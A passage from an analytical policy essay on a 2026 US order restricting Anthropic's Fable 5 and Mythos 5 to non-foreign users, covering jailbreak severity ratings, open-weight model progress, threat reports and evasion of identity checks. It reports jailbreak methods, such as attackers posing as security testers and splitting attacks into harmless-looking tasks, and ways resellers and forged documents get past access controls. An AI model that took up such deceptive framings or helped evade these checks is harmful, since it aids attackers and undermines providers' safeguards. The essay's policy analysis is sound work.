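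- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A few days later, Anthropic published a fuller draft that adds the four scores together and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Reviewers may not lower the result, but they may raise it if it seems to understate the danger, for example because the jailbreak has exposed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

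Under the draft, a jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however easy or well known the technique is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of both extremes. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and help with a basic database attack that common tutorials already explain is CJS-0.

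The table applies the draft to Amazon's finding and to an imaginary universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026. The ratings are estimates.

| Criterion | Amazon's finding | Universal jailbreak, posted online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right | Highest: expert-level exploits that other available tools could not write |
| Breadth | Low to middling: several flaws, one exploit | Highest: any offensive task |
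| Ease of weaponization | Middling: a simple prompt, then manual work | High: one prompt gives a working attack |
| Discoverability | High: three ordinary words | Highest: already public |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Amazon's finding gets the lowest rating only because of the rule about zero capability gain. If "fix this code" had exposed even a few flaws that other tools would miss, the scoring would have continued, and the simplicity of the prompt would have counted heavily against Anthropic. An official who did not trust Anthropic's comparison could reach a much higher level on the same scale. Such doubts affect the universal jailbreak's rating less, but the jailbreak would score lower on discoverability if specialists had needed months to find it and then kept it secret.

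The draft also makes a jailbreak's rating depend on what other companies sell. Each new model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards raises the baseline, so the same jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe even though Fable 5 has not changed. Anthropic accepts this and gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have helped attackers a great deal if it had found Log4Shell before anyone else, but finding it today gives them nothing because every security scanner already detects it. This is a reasonable way to measure what one bypass adds, but it is a poor guide to the total danger from all the models on the market.

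### Foreign availability

US export law has long had a similar idea, called foreign availability. It applies when a country can get a product of comparable quality from outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. Exporters can then argue for lifting the control, since it reduces their sales without stopping the country from getting a comparable product.

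The best-known dispute of this kind was over encryption in the 1990s. The US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and generally let companies export only versions with short keys, which are easier to guess. Netscape, for example, offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values as the 40-bit keys in its version for foreigners. But the methods behind strong encryption were already public, so programmers abroad could write their own software. Kahn recounts that the cryptographer Adam Back made this point in 1995 by printing three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt, with a notice on the back that the shirt was a munition and could not leave the country, and Moussouris suggested a new shirt with "fix this code" on the front.

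In 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control, but declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. This argument has some merit. Many people use whatever comes with their computer, so keeping strong encryption out of popular American products could leave more foreign messages readable, even if a determined spy could find a substitute. The government largely gave up the restrictions in 2000.

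That defence works less well for AI models and hacking, because the people of concern are the determined ones, who will look for a substitute. But substitutes take longer to appear for AI models than for encryption, which helps the government. A competent programmer can write encryption software from a published description, while very few organisations can train a frontier model.

In June, the foreign availability test would have given different results for the two jailbreaks in the table. According to Anthropic's figures, Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report, so a comparable foreign product existed. But no foreign product offered anything comparable to Mythos 5's full abilities. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, completed about a third of The Last Ones on average.

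### How quickly substitutes appear

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks and one released nearly seven months earlier on simulated networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

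The open-weight models were also cheaper, and their safeguards did little to hinder the testers. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was less capable. When V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again a few times.

On 16 October, Epoch AI separately estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months. The leading open-weight model in its comparison was GLM-5.3. In May, Epoch had estimated a four-month gap for AI abilities in general, so open-weight developers may be slower to catch up in hacking than in other skills. The different tests and dates make this uncertain.

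A week after Epoch's October estimate, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not add to what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

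| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved well over twice as many as Kimi K3 had three months earlier. Its hacking skill probably comes largely from its general ability to write and understand code, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Similarly, Anthropic's Opus 5 became better at finding flaws than Opus 4.8, although Anthropic did not train it specifically for cyber tasks. One company's restraint also achieves little if others do not share it. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model, which attackers could use instead, scores higher.

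Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, so Moonshot did not need to build a new model from scratch to make this jump. The July test of Kimi K3 was therefore accurate for that model but a poor guide to what Moonshot would publish in the autumn.

In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi took over a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. There were too few attempts to show which model is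 better, but the results suggest that the two are similar. Neither model took over the hardest network, and none of the networks had human defenders.

Kimi did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, so the testers did not need a jailbreak. Each successful attack cost about $42. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 that would have rated CJS-4 in June might rate far lower now, because attackers can get similar help from a model that anyone can download.

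On 26 June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models left little point in restricting Mythos. That was premature, because Kimi K3 was still far behind a month later. But Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights by early November, less than five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Even a perfectly enforced restriction on Mythos 5 would have denied attackers its abilities for only about that long.

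Those months could still be valuable. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The Glasswing partners were using Mythos 5 for this work in June, and the order cut off their access for at least two weeks.

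## Whether foreign users are the main source of danger

AI companies publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models, and most of these people are foreign. The reports are the best public evidence for premise 4, that most attackers are foreign, and the premise is probably true. But most users of American models are foreign too, so most attackers would be foreign even if foreigners were no more dangerous than Americans. A rule that singles out foreigners needs evidence that they are more likely to attack than Americans or that their attacks do more damage, and the reports mostly can't provide it.

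### Who appears in the threat reports

Anthropic published its most detailed report in September 2026, covering activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table leaves out distillation by Chinese laboratories. (Google (2026) has seen similar attempts on its own models from private companies "all over the world".)

| Kind of misuse | Cases | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
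| Hacking | 6 | Suspected Russian state hackers; Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha; affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters; two sets of Russian-speaking criminals; a French-speaking activist |
| Covert influence | 9 | Russian state bodies or media (2); Iranian state bodies; officials of the United Arab Emirates; companies in France and Turkey; individuals in Bangladesh and Kenya; an exiled Iranian opposition movement |
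| Surveillance | 10 | Groups in or linked to China (4) and Iran (4); a consultant in Mali; an Israeli-Singaporean company |
| Weapons | 6 | Users in China (3), Russia (2) and Yemen (1) |
| Biology | 5 | Researchers whose countries Anthropic withheld |
| Dating fraud | 1 | A company in China |

Of the 32 cases outside biology, 19 trace to China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic traced none to the United States, although it did not locate every attacker.

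Some of the cases were serious. The suspected Russian state hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe, and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. They also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, a method Microsoft also described in a July report. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket, apparently without success.

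The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos-class models, so these cases are only indirect evidence about who would misuse the models covered by the June order.

OpenAI's reports similarly describe misuse by foreign users. Schneier's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) quotes the company's judgment in June 2025 that four of its ten latest cases were probably Chinese in origin. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) traces other cases to Cambodia and the Philippines, and tentatively links some influence attempts to Russia and Iran. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a later case, in which criminals in the Cambodian city of Poipet used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. The same month, OpenAI banned Russian accounts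 that had promoted a dubious think tank, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026).

Google's researchers have concentrated on government hackers. They found that state-backed groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have come to treat language models as "essential tools" for researching and targeting victims, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

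### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the best-known case, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

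The operators had built a system that connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools. Once a person chose a target, the model mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the important steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

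To get the model to cooperate, the operators falsely claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The company first wrote that the model had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

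The campaign had limited success. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. Claude's reports to the operators sometimes included passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

The 80% to 90% figure measures how much labour the model saved, not how much capability it added. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. But he also said, in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, that people did the hardest part, which was building the system around the model.

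Critics mainly doubted how much the AI had contributed. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all standard and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, welcomed the disclosure but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had actually sped up. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned the motive for the disclosure. Replying to a US senator who had expressed alarm, he wrote that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as quoted by The Stack.

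Several critics also objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have hit them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) contrasted this with a recent US government disclosure about Chinese hackers that did include such indicators. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories.

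Outsiders therefore cannot check the attribution to China, but Klein gave plausible reasons for it. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had further evidence that he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they had private ones, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, describes the attacker a little more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

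If Anthropic is right, the campaign shows that a hostile state's hackers will use an American model even when they could build or download another. It is not evidence of how often foreign users hack with American models. The deception did not depend on the hackers' nationality, since an American criminal could have told the model the same lie.

### Misuse by Americans and people in allied countries

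Americans have misused AI models too. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said a US soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosives before his rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a hotel there. According to the FBI, the American who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had also used an AI chat program to research explosives. The AI models may have added little to what either man could already do. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given the soldier only publicly available information, along with warnings.

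Other cases involve people in several countries. In February 2025, Microsoft named four members of a network it called Storm-2139, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said the group had used customers' exposed login details to get into AI services, altered the services to bypass their safeguards, and resold access to people who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States, in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

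Anthropic has reported several cases from countries friendly to the United States. In August 2025, it described a seller in Britain who had used Claude to develop ransomware. The French company in the September 2026 table was an advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and American readers were among the main targets. The Turkish company sold a system for manipulating Malaysian elections, with about 1,000 fake social media accounts.

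The French-speaking activist was one of the most effective attackers in the report. Working alone, the activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The Chinese espionage group broke into only a handful of its about 30 targets. The comparison is rough, because a political party's website is probably easier to break into than a large technology company. Anthropic did not give the activist's nationality, and a French speaker could come from France, Canada or Algeria.

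### Share of misuse and risk per user

Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. The following table uses a similar split, but its numbers are invented. In this example, 100 million people use a model, and one in 100,000 is an attacker, both in the United States and abroad. For simplicity, all users abroad are foreign and all users in the United States are American.

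| Invented example | American users | Foreign users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 million | 80 million |
| Attackers | 200 | 800 |
| Share of all attackers | 20% | 80% |
| Risk per user | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attackers in published reports | 10 | 80 |
| Share of published cases | 11% | 89% |

Foreign users make up 80% of the attackers here, although a foreign user is as likely to be an attacker as an American one. The last two rows assume that the company catches and publishes 10% of the foreign attackers but only 5% of the American ones. Someone who divided the published cases by the number of users would wrongly conclude that foreigners were twice as likely to be attackers.

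The example also shows that "most attackers are foreign" is too weak a premise to justify the rule, which has to remove a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. If foreign users get 80% of the benefit, the rule has to prevent more than 80% of the harm. Foreign attackers cause exactly 80% of the harm in this example, assuming all attackers do equal damage, so even a perfectly enforced rule would fall just short.

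Defenders of the rule can best respond that some attackers do more damage than others. If foreign attackers caused 95% of the harm, the rule would stop about 85% of it and pass this test. To make this argument, officials would need evidence of how severe foreign misuse is, as well as how many cases there are. Intelligence agencies may have such evidence, but the government has not published it.

### Why the reports cannot give rates

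Comparing misuse rates between countries requires the number of attackers and the number of users in each country. The companies' threat reports are collections of cases and provide neither. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A Russian espionage campaign is therefore more likely to be included than an American who uses a chatbot to write scam emails.

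Larger datasets have the same problem. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques, and sorted them by technique and risk level rather than nationality. The share of attackers they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Differences in detection could similarly distort a comparison between countries.

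The cases companies find also depend on where they look and who helps them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as sources of cases. One of the Russian influence cases began with a tip from a group that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenary network, and such a group will mostly find Russian operations. The Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI.

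In a search for biological misuse, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. It reported no comparable review of American institutions, so the result cannot show which group is more dangerous.

Some foreign users also break rules that do not apply to Americans. One researcher in the biology cases used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules, with the stated aim of making painkillers and other medicines. Anthropic had reasons for concern, since some of the molecules could cause paralysis and the work was part of a state-supported programme. But it banned the account for evading its regional restrictions, which a scientist in Boston making the same requests would not have broken.

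Other errors can make foreign users seem less dangerous than they are. The Russian and Iranian users in the September report hid their locations, and a researcher working on bird flu reached Claude through servers in the United States. If a company fails to detect such a disguise, it may count a foreign attacker as an American. The most skilled foreign spies may never appear in the reports. The true risk per foreign user could therefore be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

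### Foreign users and agents of hostile states

The June order's definition of a foreign person covered a Russian intelligence officer and the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, but not a Chinese agent with a US green card.

Working for a hostile state's military or security services is a much better sign of risk than being foreign. Suppose that in the invented example, 2,000 of the foreign users work for such services and 400 of those users, or one in five, are attackers. The other 400 foreign attackers are among nearly 80 million users, a rate of about one in 200,000, which is half the American rate.

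The threat reports support this distinction, though they cannot show how much misuse there really is. State-aligned organisations were responsible for nearly all the surveillance cases in Anthropic's September report. Companies look especially hard for such groups, so the case counts are biased. But even without the counts, there is reason to expect misuse from these groups, because their job is to spy on governments and track dissidents. Their victims in these cases included Uyghurs, Tibetans and Iranian dissidents living abroad, many of whom would be foreign persons under US law.

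Being from a hostile country, or even working at one of its state institutions, is weaker evidence that a user is dangerous. Most of the 35 research efforts that Anthropic found at such institutions were ordinary civilian science, although some could also have had harmful uses.

A rule against agents of hostile states would also miss many attackers. The ShinyHunters affiliates, the French-speaking activist and the Americans who asked about explosives apparently worked for no government. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes Anthropic's view that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. If so, government backing will become a less useful sign of how much damage an attacker can do.

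It can also be difficult to tell who works for a state. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives used to recruit people in Latin America. OpenAI found no sign that these employees knew who they were working for. Even a company that can read an attacker's conversations may be unsure who the attacker works for. Anthropic studied one user's attempts to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria and concluded with only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

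## Whether a nationality rule keeps dangerous users out

A rule against foreign persons can stop an attacker only if the developer can tell who is foreign and the attacker cannot easily pass as someone else. The June order gave little evidence about whether these conditions hold, because Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. But American companies have tried for years to keep out users in China and Russia, and their experience gives a fair idea of how well such a rule would work.

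### What a provider can check

Every request comes from a network address, which gives a rough location. A customer opening an Anthropic account also needs a phone number and a credit card with a matching billing address, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a study of the Chinese grey market. Anthropic can then ask for documents.

| Check | What it shows | Why it does not settle nationality |
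|---|---|---|
| Network address | Roughly where the request comes from | Foreigners live in the US, and Americans live abroad |
| Payment card | The bank's country and a billing address | Foreign residents hold US cards |
| Phone number | The country of the phone network | Foreign residents have US numbers |
| Driving licence | Name, age and face | Most US states leave out citizenship |
| Foreign passport | Citizenship of another country | The holder may also have a green card |
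| Company registration | Where the company is based, and a way to trace its owners | The staff may come from anywhere |

*The Fable 5 Shutdown*, from the newsletter privacypointers, gives the example of a developer in Texas who sends a request to a model. The provider can see that the request comes from the United States, but not whether the developer is a citizen or a visa holder.

Identity documents may not show whether a user is a foreign person. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that foreigners on visas can get US driving licences. A foreign passport can also make someone look like a foreign person when they aren't one. The Canadian engineer in Seattle would show the same passport before and after getting a green card, but would no longer be a foreign person after getting it. To apply the June order accurately, Anthropic would have had to ask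 every user for proof of US citizenship, permanent residency or protected status.

Even a perfect document check identifies only the person who opened the account. Someone else may be typing.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users in June

Anthropic was already checking some customers' identities when Lutnick's letter arrived. In April it had begun asking them for a government photo ID and a live selfie through a contractor called Persona. According to Gizmodo, Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, said in June that the company's updated policy on these checks "applies only to a small subset of users" and was unrelated to Fable or Mythos. Most users had probably never shown Anthropic a document, and those who had shown a driving licence might still have been foreign.

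Business customers were a harder problem, because thousands of people can use a model through one company's account or, as Greenberg Traurig had warned, its internal tools. Anthropic could not see who these users were and would have had to rely on what each customer told it.

Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that the other legal way to keep the models running was to get licences covering all the affected foreign nationals. Anthropic would presumably have needed to identify them for that too.

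With several months' notice, Anthropic could have verified nationality much better by collecting passports and green cards from individuals and written assurances from companies. It complained only that it could not verify nationality reliably "in real-time". The shutdown therefore shows only that a nationality rule cannot work overnight.

### The spread of identity checks

Anthropic has since extended its checks but still does not require most users to prove their citizenship. Its customer help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, lists passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries as acceptable. Businesses have to give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may run the check when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, or during a routine review.

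In October, some Claude users complained that they had lost their accounts because they held Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen with a paid subscription who lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He lost access as soon as he uploaded his passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia described similar bans.

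These complaints suggest that Anthropic may sometimes use nationality as a warning sign, but they do not prove it. Its written policy does not mention citizenship, and it had not commented. It told the user in Georgia that it had detected "a large number of signals" of rule-breaking but did not name any. Another version of its help page lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban after verification, so a Russian who signed up in Moscow and then moved might lose access for that reason.

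*Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that some Chinese passport holders passed Anthropic's checks and kept their access, while another passed on 31 October and lost the account after a second review on 12 November. A simple ban on Chinese passports would not produce this pattern. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by then, so outsiders could not calculate how often it rejected legitimate users.

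Since 20 November, OpenAI has required approval for services that give their own customers direct access to its models, and these services must investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). This is sensible because such a service knows more about its customers than OpenAI can, but it will not help much with a reseller that hides what it does.

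### How regional bans have worked

OpenAI tightened its restrictions on China in 2024. The blogger gogoduck912, who has traced the history of the Chinese market, dates the formal block to 9 July and reports that demand for middlemen then rose sharply. The blogger estimates that more than 1,000 reselling sites already existed by the end of 2023. The figures are rough, but later reporting supports the general picture. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED article from June 2026, found that people in China could generally still use ChatGPT if they disguised their location and had foreign phone numbers and payment methods.

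In September 2025, Anthropic barred majority-Chinese-owned companies from using its models, wherever those companies operate. It argued that Chinese law could force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their staff objected. The ban also covers employees of companies registered in unsupported regions, even employees who work elsewhere, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026).

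Large Chinese companies found ways round Anthropic's ownership rule. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* summarises a Financial Times investigation from July 2026. Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts through its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did not provide access but let engineers expense personal subscriptions, according to five employees. An ownership rule is particularly weak against personal subscriptions, because the account belongs to a person and the employer's name need not appear on it.

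The bans did not keep Fable 5 out of China either. WIRED reported that Chinese social media filled with users' impressions of the model soon after its release in early June. Anthropic offered it for only three days before the shutdown, so these users must already have had ways to get access.

Anthropic's financial disclosures also suggest that it often catches rule-breakers late. *Claude封号简史* ("A short history of Claude bans"; 袁, 2026) reports that, according to the company's stock market filing, 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in breach of its rules. That is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion of about $33 billion. Many of these customers may have broken rules unrelated to location, and 袁 gives no figures for the claim that Chinese users contributed a large part. But all of them had used and paid for the models before Anthropic identified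 them. That delay matters for hacking, since an attacker may need only a few days.

All this evidence is biased towards people who got through, because those who tried and gave up seldom appear in the news. However, Черкесова's *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude* reports that users in Russia and Hong Kong lost access in October even though they had disguised their location. Osawa's *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* found that Anthropic had "quietly flourished in China" because businesses evaded its restrictions, but that new identity checks threatened to end this. The bans therefore stop some people, but nobody has measured how many.

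### The market in resold access

Many Chinese users buy access to Claude from resellers instead of opening an account with an American company. The resellers, known in Chinese as transfer stations, pass requests to Claude through accounts outside China. Qian found that they advertised openly and that their customers included professors, students and software companies. Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, which may reflect this trade. This is weak evidence on its own, because Singapore also has a large technology industry.

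Different people usually supply the accounts, run the reselling service and sell to the final customer. Qian argues that this makes the market hard to close, since a new operator can replace a banned one within hours and use the same suppliers. Each new control has also created a business in evading it. When companies required foreign phone numbers, suppliers rented them out. When Anthropic began asking for photographs and documents, some suppliers forged them, and others looked for real people to complete the checks. Qian reports, partly from informal conversations, that agents recruit such people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, November 2026) also describes a trade in synthetic documents and stand-in account holders.

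A worldwide nationality rule would be harder to evade than the regional bans in one respect. A stand-in from Kenya can open an account in a country that Anthropic serves, but would fail a test for US citizenship or residency. Resellers would instead need American stand-ins, stolen American identities or access through an American company. These would probably cost more, though there are no published prices to show how much. Evidence from the regional bans may therefore overstate how easy it would be to evade a well-enforced nationality rule.

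### How much evasion the rule can tolerate

Evasion can greatly reduce the benefit of a nationality rule. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people are capable of a serious attack with a jailbroken model, and 80 of them are foreign. The rule does not apply to the 20 Americans. If 60% of the foreign attackers evade it, 48 of them keep their access and 32 lose it.

| Foreign attackers who evade the rule | Attackers stopped | Attackers remaining |
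|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 20 |
| 30% | 56 | 44 |
| 60% | 32 | 68 |
| 90% | 8 | 92 |

If 80 of 100 attackers are foreign, all attackers do equal damage, and foreigners get half of the model's benefit, a nationality rule has to stop more than 50 attackers to be the best option. It can do that only if fewer than 30 of the 80 foreign attackers (37.5%) evade it.

A nationality rule does less harm to honest foreign users who evade it, because they keep some of the benefit of access to the models. Many Chinese developers clearly do evade it, but a German hospital is unlikely to send its source code through an anonymous reseller. If attackers evade the rule more often than honest users do, the rule becomes harder to justify.

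Attackers differ in skill, so a count of blocked users can make a nationality rule look much more effective than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 attackers are foreign, and ten of those 80 are professionals who each do ten times as much damage as any other attacker. If the rule stops one of the professionals and 42 of the 70 foreign amateurs, it stops 43% of all attackers but prevents only 27% of the damage.

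### The defence of a leaky rule

Governments keep many rules that people evade, and a nationality rule may be worth having even if it stops only a third of attackers. Its defenders can argue that it makes access costly, slows large-scale use and gives grounds for enforcement, and that evading it leaves traces.

Discounted resale weakens the argument that a nationality rule makes access more expensive for dangerous users. Resellers typically charge 70% to 90% less than the official price for access to Claude, according to Qian. They can do this because they exploit free credits, share subscriptions among many customers and, in some cases, pay with stolen cards. Chinese developers also say that some resellers keep and sell customers' conversations, but Qian could not verify how common this is.

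A reseller's customers lose access when an account closes, and the reseller can read everything they send. They may also get a worse model than the one they ordered. Qian cites an audit of 17 reselling services by Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, which found that many supplied a different model from the one advertised. A service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real one. A hacker who unknowingly receives a weak model in place of Fable 5 gains little from evading the rule. But a careful hacker can compare the answers with the real model's, or avoid resellers.

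The number of accounts a user needs matters more than their price. Someone who wants to break into one company needs only one working account, but a laboratory that copies a model needs thousands and has to keep replacing them. Large operations are also easier to notice. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes more than 105,000 attempts in one month to sign up for an AI video company's free trial, from only 251 network addresses. Hardly any honest group of users would make that many attempts, over 400 per address.

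Resellers obscure many of the other traces a user leaves. When a harmful request comes through a reseller, the provider sees the reseller's address, and the account may carry requests from many unrelated customers. Anthropic uses a system called Clio to search for suspicious patterns across accounts, but Qian argues that an attacker who spreads innocent-looking steps over several resold accounts would be much harder to spot than a spammer who repeats the same prompt. A ban that pushes a dangerous user to a reseller can therefore make that person less visible, since an account opened directly would at least have given the provider one continuous record to study.

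Enforcement is a better argument for a legal rule. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Ant and ByteDance used methods that broke Anthropic's terms of service but neither US nor Chinese regulations. Anthropic could do little beyond closing accounts. An export rule would add the threat of fines and prosecution, which a multinational with an office in Singapore has good reason to fear. An anonymous reseller in China has much less reason to fear it. Qian reports that small resellers already ignore China's requirement that AI services register, and go unpunished.

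### Which attackers the rule would deter

The rule would probably deter casual misusers abroad, who have little reason to take risks when other models are available. It would also deter many large companies. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*, Alibaba has already forbidden its employees to use Claude Code, after reports that hidden code in the tool could flag users who were in China or had links to a Chinese laboratory. If fear of detection alone had this effect, a legal penalty might do more. But most employees of such companies are ordinary programmers, so keeping them out does little to prevent hacking.

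A nationality rule would partly hinder laboratories that distil models. It would raise their costs, but they have already replaced banned accounts in bulk.

A nationality rule is least likely to deter hostile intelligence services and professional criminals, who have the skills and resources to set up false accounts with little effort. The Chinese state hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude even though the company already barred users in China.

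Fable 5's safeguards withstood an attack that FAR.AI valued at more than $14,000, so the people able to bypass them would mostly be skilled, patient or well funded. These people are also the best able to pass an identity check, which is a serious difficulty for the security argument. Qian mentions that iris scans, taken from people in Cambodia and Kenya to pass another company's identity check, sold for less than $30 each. Even if an American identity cost 50 times as much, it would add only about a tenth to the cost of a $14,000 attack.

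The rule would do more good if someone published an easy jailbreak that the developer had not yet fixed. Amateurs could then use the model for serious harm, and an identity check would stop many of them. Amazon's three-word prompt would have been easy enough to copy, whatever its real danger. But Anthropic trained a classifier against it in less than three weeks, so a nationality rule would have had to work within days. In June, Anthropic had no checks ready to enforce one.

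## Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export

Lutnick could impose a nationality rule overnight because export law already treats foreign persons differently. But export law covers things that leave the country or are transferred to foreign persons, and people who used Fable 5 received only its answers. The order fits the law only if giving someone those answers, or letting them query the model, counts as exporting it.

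### The two grounds in the letter

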